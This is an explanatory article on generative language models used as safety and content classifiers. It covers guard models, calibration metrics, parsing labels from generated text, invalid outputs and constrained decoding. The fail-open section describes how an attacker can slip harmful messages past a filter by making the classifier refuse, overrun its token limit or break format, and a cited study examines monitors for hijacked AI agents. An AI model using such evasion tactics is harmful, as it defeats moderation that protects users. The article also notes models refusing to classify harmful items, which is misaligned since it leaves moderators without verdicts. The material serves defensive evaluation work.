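# Reliability and calibration of generative language models used as classifiers

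## Language models as classifiers and how classifiers are judged

Text classification is the task of giving each piece of text a label from a fixed list: spam or not spam, positive or negative, safe or unsafe. For a long time, developers usually trained a model for one such task on labelled examples, and the model returned a score for every label. A generative language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the same job by writing the label as text. A model used this way is a generative classifier, and the label it finally returns for an item is its verdict. Companies now screen chatbot traffic with such classifiers. However, the written label doesn't come with a score, and a small change to the prompt may change the label. Even when a score is available, one can't assume that items scored 0.9 for harmfulness turn out to be harmful nine times in ten. Reliability broadly means that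 verdicts are right and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Calibration means that scores match observed frequencies.

### From a prompt to a verdict

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, while the German word *Trägheit* is three tokens in the textbook's example.

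For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a logit, a real number on no fixed scale. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a four-word vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding ten to all four would not change the probabilities. To produce text, the software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

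Next-token prediction can be used for classification with little extra work. The textbook's simplest example gives the model an unfinished statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A moderation prompt works the same way but is longer. It contains a policy, the item to judge, the two permitted labels, and an instruction to answer with one of them. The instruction makes "safe" and "unsafe" far more probable than any other next token, but the softmax still assigns some probability to every token in the vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama 2, the Meta model discussed next).

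Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, used this approach to build a guard model, meaning a model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. The team, at Meta, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that in-house experts had labelled. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation itself, and the output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

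In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The correct output is "safe" if the instruction is to classify the user's message, and "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning, if it is to classify the chatbot's reply.

Suppose the logits at the first output position are 9.0 for "unsafe" and 7.0 for "safe", and every other token has negligible probability. The softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, so greedy decoding writes "unsafe". The network then runs again with "unsafe" in its input and produces the category code. Both labels are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so one can read a classifier score from the probability of the first token, as Inan and colleagues point out. The 0.88 is a token score, meaning a class probability computed from the model's probabilities for the label tokens, rescaled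 to sum to one over the permitted labels.

An application that reads only the generated text never receives that number. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a typical software wrapper for the third version of the model. The wrapper marks an item as failing if the generated text contains "unsafe", collects the category codes, and leaves the score field empty.

Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that also takes images, still uses the original model's two-line format. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes such as "S1,S2" from a list of fourteen. Other guard models use different formats. *RePolicy* (2026), a comparison of safeguards for AI agents, had to reconcile ShieldGemma, which compares the logits for "Yes" and "No", with guards that can also return "controversial". It counted "controversial" as unsafe,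 a defensible choice that affects the error rates.

### The same item through an encoder classifier

An encoder classifier processes the whole input at once and outputs one score per class through a trained output layer, without generating any text. Each position in an encoder uses the text on both sides of it, whereas generative language models are decoders, in which each position uses only the text before it.

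GLiGuard, a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), is a recent example. Given the tiger exchange, its small output network produces one logit per label. A softmax over the "safe" and "unsafe" logits gives two probabilities that sum to one. One reply can violate several of the fourteen harm categories at once, so each category's logit z goes through a separate sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The application might receive 0.88 for "unsafe", 0.81 for a crime category and values near zero for most of the rest, from a single pass through the network.

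So both systems can arrive at 0.88 for the same reply. The encoder outputs that number directly and divides probability only among the permitted labels. The generative classifier produces it as a by-product of predicting text, which always assigns some probability, and sometimes most of it, to tokens that are not labels. Inan and colleagues also tested Llama 2 without their fine-tuning on a set of real chatbot queries, and it produced only malformed text. Such text is invalid output, meaning that no permitted label can be extracted from it, and they recorded the model's performance as zero.

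An encoder cannot fail in that way, but its direct outputs can still be overconfident. Zaratiana and colleagues saw this in their early experiments and added a term to the training objective to counter it. Encoders are also not necessarily limited to a fixed set of labels. GLiGuard, for example, takes the names and descriptions of its labels as part of the input. The later section on encoder and generative classifiers compares the accuracy of the two families.

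### Why people use generative classifiers

The main attraction of a generative classifier is that the policy sits in the prompt, so the operator can change it by editing a paragraph. OpenAI's announcement of two open guard models, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of examples that people labelled under them, and has to be retrained when the policy changes. With a generative classifier, a video-game forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and get verdicts the same afternoon, without any labelled examples. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for this flexibility. In some training examples they deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list it was given. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the area under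 Llama Guard's precision–recall curve (a summary of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect) was 0.837 with its own policy in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all content. Long policies are another difficulty. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated, which is much harder than giving a binary label. The best of the fifteen models tested, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set in 54.0% of cases when rules stood alone, 35.3% when rules could override one another, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Smaller guard models trained on written policies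 also lose accuracy outside their own test sets. The 4-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reached 89.3% binary accuracy on the paper's own test set and 71.8% on another benchmark. A generative classifier can be used without labelled data, but measuring its accuracy requires labelled data, as with any other classifier.

### Measuring verdicts and scores

The example has ten labelled items, four harmful (H) and six benign (B). With two labels, the token score for "unsafe" is the sigmoid of the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. The last row gives the scores when every logit is halved.

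| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | H | H | B | H | B | B | H | B | B | B |
| Logit gap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Score | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Score, logits halved | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.119 | 0.076 |

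A threshold of 0.5 flags items 1 to 5, which gives three true positives (TP), two false positives (FP), one false negative (FN, item 7) and four true negatives (TN). In the formulas, p is the score and y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one.

| Metric | Formula | Ten items | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
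| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | harmful–benign pairs with the harmful item scored higher / all such pairs | 20/24 = 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Σₖ (nₖ/N) × abs(accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ), over bins k | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. Recall and FPR together define the operating point, which changes with the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, but it means little alone. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, notes that a guard can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. F1 is the harmonic mean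 of precision and recall, and it ignores true negatives.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Items 1 and 2 outrank all six benign items, item 4 outranks five and item 7 outranks three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

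ECE compares confidence with accuracy, here in the binned form that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Confidence is the probability of whichever label the classifier chose, so item 10 counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.993. With bins 0.1 wide, two verdicts have a confidence of 0.73 and one of them is right. Two have a confidence of 0.88, and again one is right. The other six average 0.976, and five are right. Weighting each gap by the number of items in its bin gives 0.21, or 21 percentage points of excess confidence. (Ten items are far too few for a real estimate.)

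The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label, so lower is better. Since 40% of the items are harmful, forecasting 0.4 for every item would give a Brier score of 0.24. The example classifier ranks the items decently, but its Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.23. Almost three quarters of that comes from its two confident mistakes, items 3 and 7.

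The last column shows why calibration should be kept separate from discrimination, which here means how well the score ranks harmful items above benign ones. (Authors also use the word for ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, and they do not always say which they mean.) Halving the logits moves every score toward 0.5 without changing the order of the items or moving any score across 0.5, so the first five metrics stay the same while ECE falls from 0.21 to 0.13. Temperature scaling is the same operation with a divisor fitted on labelled data. Halving helped only because these scores were too extreme; if they had been too close to 0.5, it would have made calibration worse. Halving can also change how many items are flagged at a fixed threshold other than 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags three items with the original scores and one with the halved scores.

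A classifier can also be well calibrated without being able to tell safe items from unsafe ones. If 40% of items are unsafe and a classifier gives every item a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, it labels each one safe with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it is useless as a filter because its AUROC is 0.5.

### When harmful content is rare

Four of the ten items were harmful, a far higher share than most real traffic contains. Recall and FPR each look at one class only, so they do not depend on prevalence, the share of harmful items, provided that the items within each class stay of the same kind. Precision does depend on it:

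precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 80 harmful messages but also flags 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14%, and its F1 is 0.24. Cutting the FPR to 1% at the same recall would reduce the false positives to 99 and raise precision to about 45%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier with the 5% FPR would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86.

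Whether a precision of 14% is acceptable depends on what happens after a message is flagged. It may be fine if the message then goes to a slower, more careful check. OpenAI, for example, describes running small, high-recall classifiers first and then a reasoning model on what they flag. But if a flag blocks the user, about six of every seven blocks are mistaken.

Published evaluations seldom test how a classifier performs as the share of positive cases changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that try to detect AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the eleven varied that share. One of the paper's detectors, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision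 was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of tricky benign sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117, so a false positive rate measured on easy negatives does not carry over to hard ones. A monitor built on a language model ranked sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on a second benchmark. Run on an open model with its released decision rule, it would still raise more than nine false alerts for every true one at the same 2% rate.

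## Extracting a label from generated text

Computing recall and FPR requires a predicted label for every item. A generative classifier returns text, so software called a parser has to convert it into one of the permitted labels or report that it can't. Parsers range from a one-line string comparison to a second language model. Parser errors count towards the classifier's measured error rate and can outnumber the model's own errors.

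### Searching for a label

The strictest parser accepts an output only if it is a label and nothing else. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a benchmark where models judge whether a statement in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, means the same as its informal source. The parser trims whitespace, converts the response to lower case, and accepts it if exactly "aligned" or "misaligned" remains. It rarely extracts a label that differs from the model's answer, but it rejects "Misaligned." because of the full stop.

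A more lenient parser searches the output for a label. However, "unsafe" contains "safe", so a parser that looks for "safe" first will find it whether the model answered "safe" or "unsafe". A regular expression (a formal description of a text pattern) can fix this by matching only whole words. That isn't enough for a sentiment scale with both "positive" and "very positive", because "positive" is a whole word in both, so the parser must try the longer label first.

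The table shows what four simple, case-insensitive parsers return when a moderation prompt asks for "safe" or "unsafe". The output means "unsafe" in the first four rows, is a refusal in the fifth, and is cut off at the token limit in the sixth.

| Output | Exact match | Substring, "safe" first | First whole word | Last whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe. | invalid | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
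| This is not safe. | invalid | safe | safe | safe |
| A safe reply would decline. This one is unsafe. | invalid | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Unsafe. A safe reply would decline. | invalid | safe | unsafe | safe |
| I can't help with unsafe content. | invalid | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| The reply suggests stealing a tiger, which | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Exact match extracts none of the four verdicts, but it also returns no wrong labels. The other three methods return a label for the refusal, even though the model gave no verdict.

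In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had to replace a substring parser with a whole-word regex. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B with five examples, the substring parser found no label in 76% of outputs, and macro F1 (the average of the four topics' F1 scores) was 0.256. The regex cut the failures to 2% and raised macro F1 to 0.785. With no examples, failures fell from 19.5% to zero and macro F1 rose from 0.796 to 0.907.

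The correction clearly mattered, but the paper's diagnosis doesn't quite fit its own example of a missed output. The example is a long sentence ending in "World", which the substring code printed in the paper would find. The experiment also limited outputs to 20 tokens, which would have cut the sentence off before its label. The cause of most of the original failures therefore remains unclear.

The new parser takes the first topic word it finds, so it would file "This covers the world economy, so Business" under World. With this parser, F1 still fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the drop to the model because the parser reported no failures. This assumes that every label the parser found was the right one, but a lenient parser can return wrong labels without reporting a failure. Checking this would require reading the raw outputs.

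### Asking for a marked answer

It works better to let the model write freely and ask it to put its verdict after a fixed phrase. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested this with 36 open-weight models on 15 question-answering tasks. The zero-shot prompt told the model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of outputs from which a regex could extract nothing. The first three tasks are multiple choice, the closest to classification, and MATH asks for a free-form answer.

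| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.2 | 21.8 | 32.4 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 51.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 92.1 |

Larger models generally failed less often, though with large exceptions, and a model's failure rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another. Llama 3 70B followed the format on every ARC-Easy question and almost never on MATH. Harder questions probably lead to longer answers, some of which would hit the token limit, but the failure rates don't separate truncated answers from those that ignored the format.

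A parser can extract an answer and still grade it incorrectly. On the multiple-choice tasks, the regex method put Qwen 3 32B's accuracy 23.8 points below the reference grading, which came from a large language model that agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Parse failures accounted for only 0.5 points of the gap. The other 23.3 came from comparing the extracted text with the correct answer. In one of the paper's maths examples, a model wrote the right number, 45, inside a typesetting command, and the comparison failed. A moderation parser would have the same problem if the model wrote "Final answer: unsafe (O3)" and the code compared everything after the colon with "unsafe".

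### JSON output

JSON is a text format that stores values in named fields, as in {"verdict": "unsafe"}. Software can read the field directly, so words elsewhere in the output don't affect the extracted label, but the whole output has to be well formed.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON that followed a schema, meaning a specification of the required fields and their permitted values. Only the prompt stated the schema, and nothing in the decoding enforced it. The full collection contains 1,326 failures, and the main results cover 1,126 of them, from 3,997 attempts. A program gave each failure one category:

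| Main problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown code fence (three backticks) around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text that breaks a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema's own keywords returned in place of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other malformed JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

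These tasks were more elaborate than moderation, with identifiers, lists of facts and free-text answers. A classifier that returns one field has no length limits to break, but code fences and preambles would still be a problem. The error closest to an invented label was a value outside a permitted list, which was the main problem in only eight cases.

The totals also depend heavily on one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures and failed on 66.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5%. Without Haiku, the overall failure rate was 9.3%. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed, and all had a code fence. Removing a fence takes one line of code, but only 48.0% of all fenced outputs were valid afterwards. Most of the rest also broke a length limit, which the original error message hadn't mentioned.

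JSON is particularly vulnerable to truncation, because an object without its closing brace is invalid even if it already contains the verdict. The longer of the two prompts that Qiu and colleagues tested asks for a detailed analysis in the first field and the verdict in the second, so an output that runs out of tokens during the analysis contains no verdict. Putting the verdict first would protect it from truncation, provided the parser could read incomplete JSON, but the model would then have to choose a verdict before writing its analysis.

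### A second model as the parser

A second model can interpret outputs that a regex cannot parse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter encoder to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. On multiple-choice outputs, the encoder agreed with the reference grading 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the regex method. Running the encoder only when the regex found nothing takes less compute, but it reduced agreement to 90.5%. Most of the regex method's mistakes were on answers that it had extracted but marked wrongly, so this design did not run the encoder on them.

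A second model doesn't always do better than a regex. Qwen 3 0.6B, used as the judge without further training, agreed with the reference grading on 50.2% of MMLU outputs, compared with 88.1% for the regex. These figures don't transfer directly to moderation, because the judges could see the correct answer and a live system doesn't have one.

The second model, used as a parser, may also supply its own verdict. If the first model describes a threatening message but stops without classifying it, a capable parser may well output "unsafe", and the label is then the parser's classification. Qiu and colleagues never infer a label from an explanation. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *TIPS*, where they ask models to classify ambiguous questions. Their parser is also never given the correct label, and it treats an output with two conflicting decisions as invalid.

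Training the classifier on the output format can reduce malformed responses. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on US bar exam questions, with outputs in JSON, Markdown or a numbered list. Before training, 42.7% of Llama 2's responses and 30.5% of Llama 3's were malformed. One training example from each of seven legal domains cut this to 31.0% and 12.5%, and twenty from each brought both below 5%. Constrained decoding, the subject of the next section, can prevent most format errors without training.

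### Refusals

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and a moderation prompt often contains one. The model may then respond to the request instead of classifying it. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no label, so it is an invalid output. Refusals are worse for moderation than stray code fences because they are most likely on the items the classifier is meant to catch.

The failure rates above can't show how common refusals are, because they come from news articles, exam questions, financial documents and mathematics, most of which are unlikely to trigger one. Even so, Dwivedi and Soni switched off Gemini's content filters to prevent spurious refusals on ordinary news. A moderation team would have to measure refusals on its own harmful examples and count them separately from formatting errors, since a better regex can't recover a label the model never produced.

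Treating every refusal as "unsafe" could work reasonably well if the model refuses only harmful items, but it would also flag a news report or a victim's account that triggers a refusal.

### Counting invalid outputs

Researchers exclude invalid outputs, count them as errors, or assign them a default label. Jiang and colleagues count them as errors in both accuracy and macro F1. Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard wrapper in effect assigns a default label, because an empty output or a bare refusal doesn't contain "unsafe" and so passes.

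In one results table, Qiu and colleagues count invalid outputs as wrong when calculating accuracy but exclude them from precision, recall and F1. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, switching from a short prompt to a long one reduced the number of valid outputs from 188 to 42 out of 197. Accuracy fell from 0.492 to 0.137, but F1 rose from 0.326 to 0.667. Qiu and colleagues warn against reading the higher F1 as an improvement. The model identified 22 of the 110 misaligned statements with the short prompt and 15 with the long one. Recall still rose from 0.212 to 0.577, because with the long prompt it was calculated over only the 26 misaligned statements that had a valid output.

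The choice can matter a lot even when few outputs are invalid. Suppose a moderation classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It returns 40 invalid outputs, 30 of them on harmful messages. Among the messages with valid outputs, it correctly flags 63 of the 70 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9 of the 890 benign ones.

| Treatment of the 40 invalid outputs | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
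|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 63/70 = 90% | 9/890 = 1.0% | 63/72 = 88% | 98.3% |
| Count as errors | 63/100 = 63% | 19/900 = 2.1% | 63/82 = 77% | 94.4% |
| Default to "safe" | 63/100 = 63% | 9/900 = 1.0% | 63/72 = 88% | 95.4% |
| Default to "unsafe" | 93/100 = 93% | 19/900 = 2.1% | 93/112 = 83% | 97.4% |

Recall on the same 1,000 outputs ranges from 63% to 93% depending on how invalid outputs are counted, while accuracy changes by only about four points. The overall invalid rate is 4%, but it is 30% on harmful messages and 1.1% on benign ones. If the 40 invalid outputs had been spread evenly, only four would have been on harmful messages, and treating them as safe would have lowered recall by about four points. Dwivedi and Soni recommend reporting the parse failure rate next to F1. For moderation, the rate should also be reported separately for harmful and benign messages.

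Counting invalid outputs as errors is useful for comparing models, but no deployed binary filter behaves that way. Among messages that received no valid label, it would have to pass every harmful one and block every benign one. The two default rows describe what a real filter could do.

### Failing open and failing closed

When the classifier gives no valid verdict, a filter that fails open lets the message through, and one that fails closed blocks or holds it. In the example, failing open lets through the 30 harmful messages that received no valid verdict, on top of the 7 that the classifier wrongly called safe. Failing closed stops those 30 but also flags 10 more benign messages, which roughly doubles the false alarms.

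Failing open also makes the classifier easier to attack. An attacker can get a harmful message through by making the classifier refuse, run past its token limit or answer in the wrong format, without having to make it label the message safe. Failing closed removes the incentive to do this, but a parser bug or a change of model could then block a large share of ordinary traffic. The right default therefore depends on how much harm a missed message does compared with a wrongly blocked one. The case for failing closed is much stronger for a filter that catches weapons instructions than for one that catches mild insults.

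Many failures don't need a default if the system can retry. With greedy decoding, repeating the same prompt should mostly reproduce the same output, so the retry needs to change something. Verma's pipeline added the validation error to the prompt and allowed up to three retries at each of three steps. Of 973 runs, 948 finished, though Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.36 attempts per finished run, compared with a minimum of three. All 24 of Haiku's unfinished runs ended on a length limit that its first, fenced attempt had already broken. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, so that the first message includes the length problem, but didn't test this. There is no obvious reason for an error message about formatting to turn a refusal into an answer, so a second classifier or a human reviewer is probably a better fallback for refusals.

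## Constraining the output to valid labels

Constrained decoding prevents most invalid outputs by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that cannot lead to a permitted output. Parsers and retries, by contrast, deal with an invalid output after the model has written it.

### Masking and renormalising

The software first compiles the list of labels, or a grammar such as that of JSON, into a structure that gives the permitted next tokens for every partial output. At each step it sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (the mask) and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one:

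q(t | prefix) = P(t | prefix) / Z(prefix) if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Z(prefix) = Σ P(u | prefix), over all permitted tokens u

The prefix is the prompt plus the model's output so far. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call Z the feasible mass, which is the probability the model assigned to permitted tokens before the mask was applied.

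Suppose the next token is "unsafe" with probability 0.60, "safe" with 0.30 and anything else with 0.10. The feasible mass is 0.90, and the mask turns the two label probabilities into 0.67 and 0.33. If every label is a single token, these masked probabilities are exactly the token scores from the first section. Masking can change the order of the labels only if some labels are longer than one token.

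### Constraints on syntax and constraints on the answer

Software vendors offer two kinds of constraint, and the difference matters a lot for classification. A constraint on syntax permits any valid JSON, even if it contains an unlisted label, whereas a constraint on the answer permits only the listed labels, either on their own or inside a JSON field.

| Constraint | What it blocks | What it still lets through |
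|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Preambles, code fences, missing quotes | Wrong field names, invented labels, wrong labels |
| JSON with fixed fields and a list of labels | Also wrong field names and invented labels | Wrong labels |
| A bare label from the list | Everything except the labels | Wrong labels |

Either kind of JSON can also run out of tokens before its closing brace.

*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (Martella, Martella and colleagues, 2026) shows how many errors can remain when only the syntax of the output is constrained. The study tested 26 open models of up to 4 billion parameters on 228 records of sensor data. For each record, the model had to choose a subject and a data model from a list in the prompt. All requests used the JSON mode of Ollama, a program for running models locally, but the decoding did not restrict answers to the list.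 The table gives the number of answers in four of the study's six outcome categories, leaving out the two for answers with only one of the two fields right.

| Model | Unusable output | Both fields wrong, at least one invented | Both fields wrong, both from the list | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 3.8B | 190 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 135 | 57 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0 | 124 | 1 | 5 |
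| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 186 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 188 |

Phi 3.5 often returned malformed JSON, and in one example it returned valid JSON but misspelled the field name "datamodelname", so the parser found no value for that field. Martella and colleagues say JSON mode reduces malformed output but does not eliminate it. If JSON mode used a strict mask, only truncation could produce malformed JSON, so either the mode is less strict or many outputs hit a length limit.

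Constraining the output to valid labels would have prevented Qwen 2.5 from outputting labels that weren't on the list, but the labels it output instead might still have been wrong. Gemma 3 1B already used only labels from the list and was still almost always wrong, because it gave the label for a waste container to many different kinds of records.

### A proof that the right constraint cannot hurt

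Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. Let Y* be the correct answer, T tokens long. If the software samples an answer without a mask, the chance of getting Y* is simply P(Y*). With a mask, each token's probability is divided by the feasible mass at that step, so the chance becomes

P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

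where each Z is the feasible mass on the way to the correct answer. None of them can exceed one, so the result is at least P(Y*). It is strictly larger if the mask removes any token that had some probability along that path.

The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer, and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the constraint. It also assumes that an answer counts as wrong if the parser can't extract it in the required format. If the evaluation accepts JSON inside a code fence but the mask forbids the fence, the guarantee no longer holds.

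The proof covers sampled outputs, but most of the paper's experiments used greedy decoding. A different argument shows that the mask cannot make greedy results worse. If the unmasked output is already the correct label in a permitted form, each of its tokens was the most probable of all tokens, and therefore the most probable permitted token, so the mask changes nothing. If the unmasked output is invalid, it already counts as wrong.

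Nguyen and colleagues ran eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using one only to extract answers. They tested mainly school and competition mathematics and a task that involved joining the last letters of several names. On the four-name version, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON. It scored 53.6% both with no mask and with a mask on the format alone, and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya"; with the four-letter constraint, it answered "oyaa". The format constraint alone helped most where a model often broke the format. It raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, reasoning inside JSON, from 23.1% to 86.7%.

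The test most similar to moderation was a small one that labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". In a third condition, the prompt still asked for those two words, but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing".

| Model | Accuracy with no mask | Only the two labels | Only substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92.6% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
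| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.6% | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 94.6% | 94.8% | 85.8% |

The label constraint made almost no difference, presumably because these models already answered with one of the two words. Forcing the models to answer with words that the prompt hadn't asked for lowered performance by 5.6 to 9.2 points, so the permitted labels should match the prompt exactly.

### When masking reverses two labels

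Neither argument guarantees that the constrained output is the model's most probable label. For example, with the labels "safe" and "not safe", the first token might be "not" with probability 0.5, "safe" with 0.4 and something else with 0.1. After "not", the next token is "safe" with probability 0.2. For simplicity, the output always ends after "safe".

| Label | Probability of the whole label | Rescaled over the two labels | Masking step by step |
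|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 |
| not safe | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.20 | (0.5 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.2) = 0.56 |

When whole labels are compared, "safe" leads "not safe" by 80% to 20%. With masking, "not safe" leads by 56% to 44%, and greedy decoding also returns "not safe". This happens because "not" keeps its full probability of 0.5 at the first step, although only a fifth of the outputs that start with it are permitted. After "not", the mask leaves "safe" as the only continuation and raises its probability from 0.2 to 1.

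Most of the other 0.8 probability after "not" might well be on "harmful". In that case, greedy decoding without a mask would produce "not harmful", and the mask would change it to "not safe", which means the opposite.

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem still holds here. Masking raises the probability of "safe" from 0.40 to 0.44 and that of "not safe" from 0.10 to 0.56, so a sampled output is more likely to be right whichever label is correct. But the theorem compares masking only with unrestricted sampling, where half of all outputs would be invalid, and not with rescaling the whole-label probabilities. If "safe" is correct, rescaling does better than masking, giving that label a probability of 0.80 rather than 0.44.

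### Correcting the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, described this problem for grammars in general. They aim to sample from the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the permitted ones and rescaled to sum to 1. To do this token by token, the software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the output will end up permitted if the model continues freely from there. They call this chance expected future grammaticality. Ordinary masking in effect replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example, the actual chance is 1 after "safe" and 0.2 after "not", so the weights at the first step are 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which restores the 80 to 20 split.

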